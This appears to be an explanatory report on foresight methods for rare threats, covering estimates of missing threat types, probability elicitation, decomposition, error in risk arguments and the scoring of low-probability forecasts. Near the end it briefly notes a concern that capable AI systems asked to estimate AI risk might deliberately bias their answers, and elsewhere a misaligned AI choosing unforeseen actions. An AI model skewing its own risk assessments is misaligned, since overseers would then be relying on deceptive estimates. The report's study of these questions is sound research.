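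*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects such methods for vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause and because the inputs are not statistically independent. Böhme partly avoids the first objection by counting paths, which software can tell apart automatically. Foresight analysts have no such tool for scenarios, and their scenarios are not independent either.

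### An invented example

This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence that the formulas work for foresight. An exercise produces 22 scenarios, and analysts assign each to one of 12 types of threat. Seven types appear once and three appear twice. The other two types account for the remaining nine scenarios.

The chance that the next scenario brings a new type is 7/22, or about 32%. This is not the chance that any of these threats will occur. The estimated total number of types is 12 + (7 × 6)/(2 × 4) = 17.25, so about five are still missing. The seven types that appear in only one scenario are outliers only if they also fit none of the shared themes.

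Suppose a second analyst decides that two of the types that appear only once are the same threat. That leaves 11 types, of which five appear once and four appear twice. The table shows the effect of this change and two others.

| Analysts' decision | Types | Appear once | Appear twice | Chance that the next is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coding | 12 | 7 | 3 | 32% | 17 |
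| Merge two types that appear once | 11 | 5 | 4 | 23% | 13 |
| Split a type that appears twice | 13 | 9 | 2 | 41% | 25 |
| Drop the seven scenarios with single types | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 5 |

Merging two types cuts the estimated number of missing ones from about five to two. Dropping the outliers distorts the estimate most, because the exercise then appears to have found everything. Schmitz and Rahmann note that microbiologists often remove types that appear only once, since many come from errors in reading DNA. Foresight analysts who do the same without checking for errors discard most of the information about what is missing.

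The estimates would be imprecise even if everyone agreed on the coding. mothur's *Chao*, the documentation for a microbiology program, describes how to calculate a 95% confidence interval. For the original coding, the standard version of that calculation gives a range of about 13 to 40 types. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is below 1/n. For 22 scenarios, this guarantees only that the typical error is less than about 21 percentage points, which is a wide margin for an estimate of 32%.

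### Where the assumptions fail

Both formulas treat the scenarios as independent draws from the same source. In threatcasting they aren't fully independent, because each group writes three or four stories and all the groups hear the same experts. If a group keeps returning to its favorite threat, fewer threat types appear only once, and the exercise looks more complete than it is. If groups avoid repeating themselves, the exercise can look less complete than it is.

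Another problem arises when facilitators change the instructions between rounds, because the new instructions can lead to scenarios in a whole area that couldn't be predicted from the earlier ones. Böhme describes something similar in fuzzers, which use earlier discoveries to choose later inputs. In one test, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements after 10 minutes. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

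The requirement of one type per scenario is also hard to meet. The appliance story involves a flood of false orders, a supply chain failure and a dirty bomb. If analysts count all three, f1/n becomes the average number of new types to expect in the next scenario instead of the chance of finding at least one. If the seven types that appear only once all came from three stories, the chance that another scenario would contain anything new would be closer to 3/22, or 14%.

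Even with perfect coding, the estimate would cover only threats that the same kinds of people might write about after the same briefings and prompts, not all the threats in the world. Schmitz and Rahmann also found that simple estimates of this kind tend to be too low when samples are small and some types are much more common than others. It is therefore better to read the estimate in the example as "at least 17, if the coding is right" than as "17".

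### When more scenarios stop adding new types

Qualitative researchers use "saturation" for the point at which more material stops being useful. *Saturation in qualitative research* distinguishes four meanings: the categories of a theory are complete, no new themes are appearing, the researchers have enough examples of themes they chose in advance, or new data repeat the old. For a foresight exercise, the most useful meaning is that additional scenarios no longer add new types of threat.

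*Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian aged care homes, measures saturation by dividing the number of new codes, or labels, in a run of interviews by the number of codes in an initial set. It treats 5% or less as saturation. If the first 18 scenarios in the invented example contained 11 types and the last four added one, the result would be 1/11, or 9%, so the exercise would not have reached saturation.

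If the first 18 had contained all 12 types, the result would be 0% and the exercise would pass. But seven types would still appear only once, and the Good–Turing estimate would remain 32%. At that rate, four scenarios in a row would bring nothing new about 21% of the time. *Overcoming Challenges in Implementing Condition Monitoring Services*, a study based on 13 expert interviews, cites the absence of new themes in the last three as part of its evidence for saturation. Planners who use such a rule should also report how many types appeared only once.

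In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object to attempts to measure saturation in thematic analysis. Their doubts apply here too, because the number of types depends partly on the analyst, as the merged and split types show. Reporting the results under more than one coding lets readers see this.

*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* suggests looking at salience, or how often or how early people mention something, because researchers usually want the most important themes rather than a complete list. This approach suits a study of common concerns, but ranking threats by how often they appear would put every outlier last.

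If new types of threat are still appearing, another round is worthwhile. To find threats the first groups could not have imagined, planners should invite different people, brief them differently, and analyze the new scenarios separately before combining them with the old ones.

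## Estimating the probability of a rare threat

After recording an outlier and checking its story, a planner still has no probability for it. Planning without a number still involves a judgement about likelihood. A port that keeps no spare radiation detector, for example, is acting as if it is unlikely to need one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should treat warnings about AI, argues that people must work with imprecise and disputed expert probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their concerns.

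### Six causes of poor estimates

Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, name six causes of poor calibration, a mismatch between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. All six could affect an estimate of the probability that Nigeria's AI doctors have a hidden flaw, as in the story from the 2017 workshop.

The first cause is a sparse reference class. The more narrowly analysts define an event, the fewer past cases they can count. The failure of the AI doctors has few close precedents. Goodwin and Wright give a more extreme example, the Gulf Stream stopping within twenty years, which has no precedent.

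A large reference class can also mislead analysts if it is outdated or contains no extreme events. Suppose a health ministry has records of ten million diagnoses that doctors made using software. The doctors caught some of the software's mistakes, so the records are a poor guide to a system that works alone. And if the worst fault on record harmed 40 patients, analysts may assume that no fault could harm 40,000.

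Analysts with good data can still choose the wrong statistical model. Goodwin and Wright repeat Taleb's point that if price changes followed the normal distribution (the bell curve), a fall as large as the 1987 stock market crash, which was 20 standard deviations, would happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe. With the AI doctors, the mistake would be to treat clinics as independent when they all run the same software. If that software has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault in a given year, there is a 1% chance that all 100 clinics have the fault. Treating the clinics as independent would put that chance at 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

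Mistakes about cause are harder to spot, because a wrong theory can fit the data well. Hospitals that adopted the AI early may have fewer deaths because the AI works, or because richer hospitals with more nurses bought it first. An analyst who wrongly credits the AI will underestimate the danger of introducing it in poor rural clinics.

Cognitive biases are systematic errors that come from mental shortcuts. People give high probabilities to events they can easily recall, and may treat an event that has never happened as impossible. They also neglect how often similar events happen. In a study that Goodwin and Wright cite, more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although as few as 33% of new businesses survived. People also start from a familiar figure and adjust it too little. If each of 100 parts of a diagnostic system has a 0.9 chance of working,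 the system seems reliable, but the chance that all 100 work is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

The last cause is frame blindness, or seeing a problem in only one way. A ministry that asks whether the AI is more accurate than the average doctor may never ask what happens when every clinic makes the same mistake. Goodwin and Wright describe a scenario exercise at a European bank months before the American subprime mortgage crisis. The directors showed no awareness of anything that could cause such a crisis, and the bank was considering more subprime lending.

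### What experts, panels, markets and scenarios can offer

Experts can estimate probabilities well under the right conditions. US weather forecasters' own judgements were more accurate than the available statistical techniques for some kinds of weather. The forecasters had plenty of data, made forecasts constantly and soon learned whether they were right. Life insurance underwriters rarely learn this, since a customer may die twenty years after the decision. In one experiment, they did little better than lay people. In an earlier review, Bolger and Wright counted six studies in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed poorly. They attributed the difference mainly to whether the task was familiar and whether experts could learn from feedback. Nobody gets regular feedback on nationwide failures of medical AI, so Goodwin and Wright see no reason to trust expert estimates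 of such events by default.

They judge Delphi, the method of questioning experts anonymously in several rounds, more favorably. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Few of these studies concerned rare disasters, and many used students. One experiment suggests that the method works because panelists see each other's reasons. People who received other panelists' reasons changed their estimates less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes tended to be improvements. Most organizers, however, have had panelists exchange only numbers.

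In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. The price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Markets respond quickly to news and have done well on elections, sports and the Oscars, where the possible outcomes are few and known. Goodwin and Wright found less evidence that markets predict rare events well, and somebody has to imagine an event before anyone can trade on it. Traders also don't exchange reasons. A contract worth a tenth of a cent on an AI threat ten years away would give them little incentive to do careful research.

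Goodwin and Wright value scenario planning because it makes causal reasoning visible, but they warn that a vivid, detailed story can make people too confident and that participants tend to write about whatever is in the news. They conclude that every method has serious weaknesses, and that organizations should either protect themselves against events they cannot predict or have outsiders and dissenters challenge their thinking. Their argument against trusting a precise figure is convincing, but it is a weaker argument against estimating at all, because a planner may only need to know whether a threat is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

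### Stating the event

A rough estimate is easier to check and improve if the planner reaches it in a fixed order:

1. State what would happen, where and by when.
2. Find the nearest reference classes and note how they differ from the threat.
3. Split the causal chain into steps, and estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.
4. Ask several people for ranges, separately, before they discuss them.
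5. Add the other routes to the same harm.
6. Report a range and the assumptions behind it.

To estimate the probability of a threat such as the misbehaving appliances, the event must be worded precisely enough that people can later agree whether it happened. "Someone smuggles a dirty bomb through a New York port within ten years, while a detector is out of service because software delayed its parts" is specific enough. The broader event "someone smuggles a dirty bomb through a New York port within ten years" is too, but it needs a separate estimate.

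A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, but people often judge that it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with 115 participants at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together.

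This mistake is the conjunction fallacy. An invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, which makes the longer story easier to believe. Scenarios have the same effect because they explain how something could happen. A planner can test for the fallacy by asking one group to estimate the probability of the full appliance story and another to estimate the probability of the broader event alone. If the first group's estimate is higher, the detail has probably persuaded them.

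### Counting past cases

No reference class will match the appliance story, but several cover parts of it. Maintenance logs show how often detectors are out of service and for how long. Freight records show how often urgent parts arrive late, and governments keep records of seized radioactive material. The planner should write down how each class differs from the threat. For example, the freight records may come from a period when people still set the priorities.

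Experts can help find similar past cases if someone organizes the search. In structured analogies, a method Green and Armstrong tested on conflicts, experts list such cases, state how each ended and rate how closely it resembles the new case. An administrator then combines their answers into a forecast. Goodwin and Wright report that this improved accuracy significantly, but warn that attention to past cases can distract people from events that have no precedent.

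Often a rare threat has never been observed. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not occurring in any of the n trials. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher than this limit, the event would have had a better than 95% chance of occurring at least once.

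Suppose testers try the AI doctor on 1,000 patients and find no dangerous misdiagnosis. The upper limit on the rate of dangerous misdiagnosis is then 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In a country with a million diagnoses a year, that still allows up to 3,000 dangerous errors a year. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million patients without a dangerous error.

The limit is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, not a best estimate. A port that has gone 20 years without a smuggled bomb gets a limit of about 15% a year, which is far too high to be useful. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that the probability stays the same and that someone would notice the event. If all 1,000 patients were adults, the test would provide no evidence about babies. The last assumption is doubtful for a hidden flaw, which by definition people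 have not yet noticed.

### Splitting the causal chain

People find it hard to judge very small probabilities directly. Goodwin and Wright doubt that anyone can reliably tell 0.00001 from 0.0000001. Decomposition splits a threat into steps, so forecasters can estimate several more familiar probabilities instead of one very small one, and records exist for some of the steps.

The appliance story has five steps: the flood of orders, the priority for food, the late parts, the bomb getting through and the explosion. If each has a probability of 0.3 once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or 0.24%. If each has a probability of 0.5, it is 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, or about 3.1%. Few people could defend choosing 0.3 over 0.5 for any single step, yet using 0.5 for all five makes the total almost thirteen times as large.

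The number of steps also affects the estimate. An analyst who describes the same plot in ten steps and gives each a probability of 0.5 gets an overall probability of about 0.1%, although the threat hasn't changed. Many small steps with moderate probabilities are a warning sign that the estimate may be too low. For example, once the software has put food first, parts may be almost certain to arrive late, so that step should have a probability near 1.

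Estimates also go wrong when analysts multiply the probabilities of steps as if the steps were independent. Suppose two steps each have an overall probability of 0.3. If they are independent, the probability that both happen is 0.09. If the second has a 0.8 chance once the first has happened, the probability of both is 0.24. In the appliance story, attackers who caused the flood of orders on purpose probably have a bomb ready, but an accidental flood would help only someone who happened to be waiting.

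*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so an attacker who succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at another. Modeling every such link is laborious, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be connected and ten quantities have forty-five. Cross-impact analysis, a technique reviewed in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), deals with part of the problem by asking experts how events affect each other's likelihood. For a single outlier, it is usually enough to ask how likely each step is if everything before it has already happened.

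Breaking a scenario into steps does not correct a mistake in the scenario. If the port has a spare detector, or a bomb could easily arrive by road, even careful estimates for the five steps will not give the right probability for the threat.

### Asking people for numbers

Estimators should work alone at first, because if the most senior person speaks first, the others may adjust their figures to fit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a modified form of Delphi called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts give individual estimates, discuss their differences and estimate again, and the organizers combine the results. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first is meant to reduce overconfidence.

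Questions for experts should tie their estimates to something specific. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts to assume that a certain coding task is the hardest an AI model can solve, and then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the model would be to develop a given type of malware. It defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Experts would each interpret a vaguer question, such as "How much would AI help criminals?", differently.

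The format in which people answer can greatly change their estimate of a rare threat. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 2%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 30 million, roughly 600,000 times lower.

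Either format can bias answers towards the numbers it suggests. A percentage box suggests numbers from 1 to 99, while examples such as the odds of a lightning strike suggest very small ones. Because the format and the examples changed together, the survey cannot separate their effects. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among people practiced in forecasting. That is plausible, but the public survey did not test it.

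A planner can ask for the same probability in both formats and ask anyone whose answers are inconsistent to reconsider. It may also help to ask whether the bomb is more or less likely than a fire that closes the port in the same period. A comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a plan for further research, recommends studying such comparisons. It also suggests giving less weight to people who handle small probabilities badly. An organizer could identify them with a few questions about dice or lotteries.

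In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. Disagreement also grew when the experts considered more capable AI. A planner who wants to estimate the expected harm from an outlier should therefore spend at least as much effort on how much damage it would do as on its probability.

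### Adding other routes to the same harm

A dirty bomb could reach New York by routes that don't involve refrigerators. An official might bribe an inspector, or the detector might fail for some ordinary reason. If the appliance route has a probability of 0.24% and four independent routes have 1% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9976 × 0.99⁴, or about 4.2%. Most of that probability comes from the other four routes, not from the appliance scenario that drew attention to the threat.

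Estimators tend to overlook routes to a threat that nobody has listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. They asked people to divide 100 imagined cases of a car failing to start among the branches of the diagram. Some people saw the full version, which had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for "all other problems". Others saw versions with three of the specific branches missing.

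| Version of the diagram | Share people gave to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| All six specific branches | 7.8% | – |
| Without the starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without the battery, fuel system and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The right-hand column shows the total share that people with the full diagram gave to the missing branches. People who never saw these branches moved only a small part of that total to "all other problems". Car mechanics made the same kind of mistake, so knowing the subject was not enough to prevent it. People also judged a cause to be more important when the researchers split it into two branches. In a foresight exercise, people could likewise give more weight to a threat that has two separate stories.

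The experiment concerned the causes of a failure that had already happened, so it does not show how badly people misjudge the probability of a new one. But nearly everyone knows something about cars, and estimators have even less chance of noticing what is missing when they assess an unfamiliar AI system. One precaution is to ask a second group to list ways the harm could happen before it sees the first group's list.

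The final estimate should cover all the routes and show the appliance route separately. Suppose the estimators give the appliance route 0.24% to 3.1% and all the others together 2% to 8%. If the routes are independent, the total is about 2% to 11% over ten years. This range combines the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other, which is reasonable if the estimators were similarly optimistic or pessimistic about every route. If a spare detector is worth its price at any probability above 1%, it is worth buying anywhere in this range.

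### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Sometimes an analysis produces a probability so small that it seems to end the discussion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

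Suppose engineers calculate a one in a million chance that a diagnostic AI will fail across a whole country. There is a 1% chance that their reasoning contains a serious error, and if it does, the chance of failure is one in a thousand. The total probability of failure is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million, of which 10 in a million comes from the possibility that the engineers are wrong.

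Serious errors are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of all papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and not every flawed paper is retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, and most of these errors came from rounding or copying.

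Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of the time did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with the force of 15 megatons of TNT instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. For the AI doctors, an error of theory would be a wrong idea of how the system reaches a diagnosis, a model error would be leaving out shared software, and a calculation error would be a mistake in a spreadsheet.

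Some people have feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. For one collider, physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year from a hypothetical form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but even if planets were often destroyed, anyone doing the calculation would be on one that had survived. Their corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw does not always mean that the danger is greater.

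*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. A physicist speaking at Oxford put the chance of a black hole disaster at a later collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there were only a one-in-a-million chance that his reasoning was wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was. The chance of disaster would still be one in a trillion, or 10²⁸ times the stated figure.

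When a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so an error probably means that the estimate is too low. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also apply the argument to their own method. If a reported risk is one in a billion and their method raises it to one in a million, a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong should still settle on about one in ten million.

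The weakest part of the method is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this probability is for colliders. When a proof of safety fails, people are left with what they believed before they read it, because the failure is not evidence of danger. Someone who can choose the probability freely can make any risk look serious. The formula is therefore better for showing that a tiny estimate implies too much certainty than for producing a new estimate.

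For larger probabilities, the correction may be small. If the 0.24% estimate for the appliance route had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the true figure in that case were 1%, the total would be 0.25%. But a story about events ten years away deserves less trust than a calculation in physics. If the chance of error were 30% and the true figure in that case were 3%, the total would rise to about 1.1%.

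Using several independent arguments makes a conclusion less vulnerable to a flaw in any one of them. A later safety study of black holes argued that they would evaporate, that any stable ones would keep an electric charge that let matter stop them, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion would fail only if all three arguments did. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation, and setting a team that tries to demonstrate the risk against one that tries to assess it objectively. For an outlier scenario, a second group could use past cases to estimate the harm without seeing the causal chain.

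### Separate people for stories and numbers: "Dark Speculation"

People who write a scenario are poorly placed to estimate its probability, because they have just worked to make it believable. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that different people write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities. The proposal is modeled on a request that the US government sends to insurers about terrorism. The government describes a car bomb that scatters radioactive cesium in Atlanta, specifies the street corner, hour and wind, and asks each insurer how much it would lose. No such attack has happened, but insurers can still work out which of their customers would be in the path of the dust.

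Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into three groups: events that people have observed, events that people have imagined but not observed, and events that nobody has yet imagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. The proposed process runs in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurance company, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe involving AI.
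2. A separate community of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

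The central calculation multiplies an event's annual frequency by its average loss. If underwriters expect an event once in 200 years, with an average loss of $2 billion, the expected loss is 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million a year. The agency adds up these figures across events, but the total leaves out events nobody has imagined, however large.

The main mathematical result compares the estimate from this process with that of an analyst who does not speculate systematically. Suppose observed risks cost $30 million a year and the imagined event adds $10 million, so the process estimates $40 million a year. An analyst who would notice only 20% of the imagined risk estimates $32 million, which is $8 million too low. In general, the shortfall is (1 − π) × frequency × loss, where π is the share of the imagined risk that the analyst notices anyway, and frequency and loss are those of the imagined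 event. Carpenter and colleagues also show that this analyst underestimates how much losses could vary, and that speculation helps most early on if ordinary analysts improve with time. The stopping rule they derive from this is to commission another story only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it.

These results measure error against the process's own estimate rather than the truth. If the imagined event really costs only $1 million a year, the true total is $31 million. The analyst who barely speculated is then off by $1 million and the elaborate process by $9 million. The model assumes that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero, which nobody can check for an event that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who exaggerate a risk. They find that separating the roles helps when the underwriters are skeptical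 enough to correct an alarming story, but they don't show that underwriters are that skeptical.

The model also assumes that catastrophes are independent and arrive at a constant average rate. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in clusters once criminals discover a new method, that a power failure can spread to other systems, and that a misaligned AI might choose actions nobody has prepared for. Losses can be added up only if the scenarios do not overlap. If the agency estimates losses from both the appliance plot and a separate scenario about a dirty bomb in New York, it may count some of the same explosions twice.

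In the Atlanta example, insurers can estimate the damage from one bomb on one corner at 11:00 in the morning, but the probability of exactly that event is practically zero. To estimate a frequency, underwriters have to decide which other bombs, corners and cities count as the same event. The government asks only for losses, so its request is a precedent for that half of the proposal but not for estimating frequency. Carpenter and colleagues want detailed stories because detail shows where someone could intervene. But for frequency estimates, the agency should also supply a plain definition of the wider class, or the detail will make the conjunction fallacy more likely.

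Despite these gaps, separating the roles is sensible and takes little effort. The organizers of an exercise could give the record sheets to people who did not help write the stories. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that trying their process is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

### Expert estimates of frontier AI risk in 2026

Regulators increasingly expect AI companies to estimate the probability of rare threats, especially from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The European Union's code of practice asks for "state of the art" risk modeling but does not define it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert estimates, may be necessary for severe risks with little historical data, but that its proper use and limits for frontier AI remain "underexplored".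 They also warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of risk.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop where 22 specialists discussed who should estimate the probability of a rare threat. Experts in a field such as biology or cybersecurity give the most valid answers, but few of them know AI well. Skilled general forecasters can compete with specialists on some questions, though the participants were unsure whether this holds for highly technical steps in an attack. The remaining option is to have language models play the role of experts, which is far cheaper.

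Early results for simulated experts are mixed. In the study with nine cybersecurity experts, the models' probability estimates closely followed the experts'. But the models often predicted that AI would have a much smaller effect on quantities such as the number of attacks, and their estimates of total risk were lower. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI, where the experts disagreed most. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests panels of language models on risk estimates, cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings. Jackson and colleagues see asking AI systems to judge the dangers of AI as circular, and more capable systems might deliberately bias their answers.

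The workshop participants did not settle on a method, but they expected many current estimates to be too low, because each model covers only a few chosen scenarios. They doubted that more detailed models are worth building on such thin evidence, and preferred to combine several rough methods to get at least the order of magnitude right. They regarded validation as one of the least developed parts of the field, because the catastrophes have not happened and there are no outcomes to compare with the estimates.

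One partial substitute is sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In the appliance story, raising the probability of a single step from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the total from 0.24% to 0.41%. But if the estimators disagree about whether the port would be without a working detector, and their figures for that step range from 0.05 to 0.9, the total varies by a factor of 18 because of one fact that the port's maintenance office could look up.

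## Checking low-probability forecasts against what happened

A forecast of a 1% chance can be correct even if the event happens, because one in a hundred such events should happen. To judge a forecaster, a planner needs a collection of their forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 2, someone who gave rain a 50% chance scores −1 if it rains, and someone who gave it 25% scores −2. A forecaster who was certain and correct scores 0, while one who called an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens. The more common Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. It barely distinguishes between small probabilities, since forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.980 and 0.998 when the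 event happens.

Good forecasting takes resolution as well as calibration. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) asks the language models it tests to aim for both. A forecaster who gives each of 100 threats a 1% chance is well calibrated if one of them happens, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which one it will be.

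### 1% against 0.1%

Suppose one forecaster gives every threat on a list a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If a threat occurs, the evidence favors the 1% forecaster by 10 to 1 (0.01/0.001). Someone who trusted them equally before should now think the 1% forecaster is ten times as likely to be the better guide.

If one forecaster gives a threat a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%, and the threat does not happen, the evidence favors the 0.1% forecaster by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. After 100 independent threats that all fail to happen, the ratio is still only about 2.5 to 1, because the chance of that record is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, if the 0.1% forecaster is right and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, if the 1% forecaster is right. It takes about 330 threats that don't happen to reach 20 to 1, and a single threat that does happen then reduces the ratio to 2 to 1.

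An exercise that produces 22 threats would have to run 15 times to reach 330, and the planner would then have to wait ten years for each set of results.

Correlated events make the record even less informative. Suppose 100 countries adopt the same diagnostic AI. The 1% forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the software has a hidden flaw and that a flaw would cause a disaster in one country in ten. The 0.1% forecaster agrees about the effects but puts the chance of a flaw at 1%. If no country has a disaster, the software almost certainly has no such flaw. The evidence then favors the 0.1% forecaster by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1 to 1, instead of 2.5 to 1.

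The same correction applies when disasters occur. If one flaw causes disasters in five countries, an analyst who treats them as independent will calculate odds of more than 40,000 to 1 in favor of the 1% forecaster. The correct odds are 10 to 1, because the five disasters are evidence of only one flaw.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to score forecasts on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Williams, who wrote up the biological-risk results with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but other posts from the Institute swap the two numbers. Superforecasters had outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. The Institute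 recruited experts through advertisements and organizations that work on existential risk, so these experts were probably more worried than their colleagues.

Participants made forecasts alone and then joined teams, where they shared their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds. The Institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and AI experts 8.6%. Even a much later forecast might have missed it, because a three-person team at OpenAI began its attempt only a few months before the contest, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

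The participants also underestimated how well AI would do on three standard tests. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts. The last column shows how strongly each result favors the experts.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability | Odds in favor of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |
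| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the four results were independent. All four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so the true odds are much lower, perhaps not far above those for a single row.

The experts had no such advantage across the whole set of results. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers had become known. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Both were too hopeful about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide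 from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

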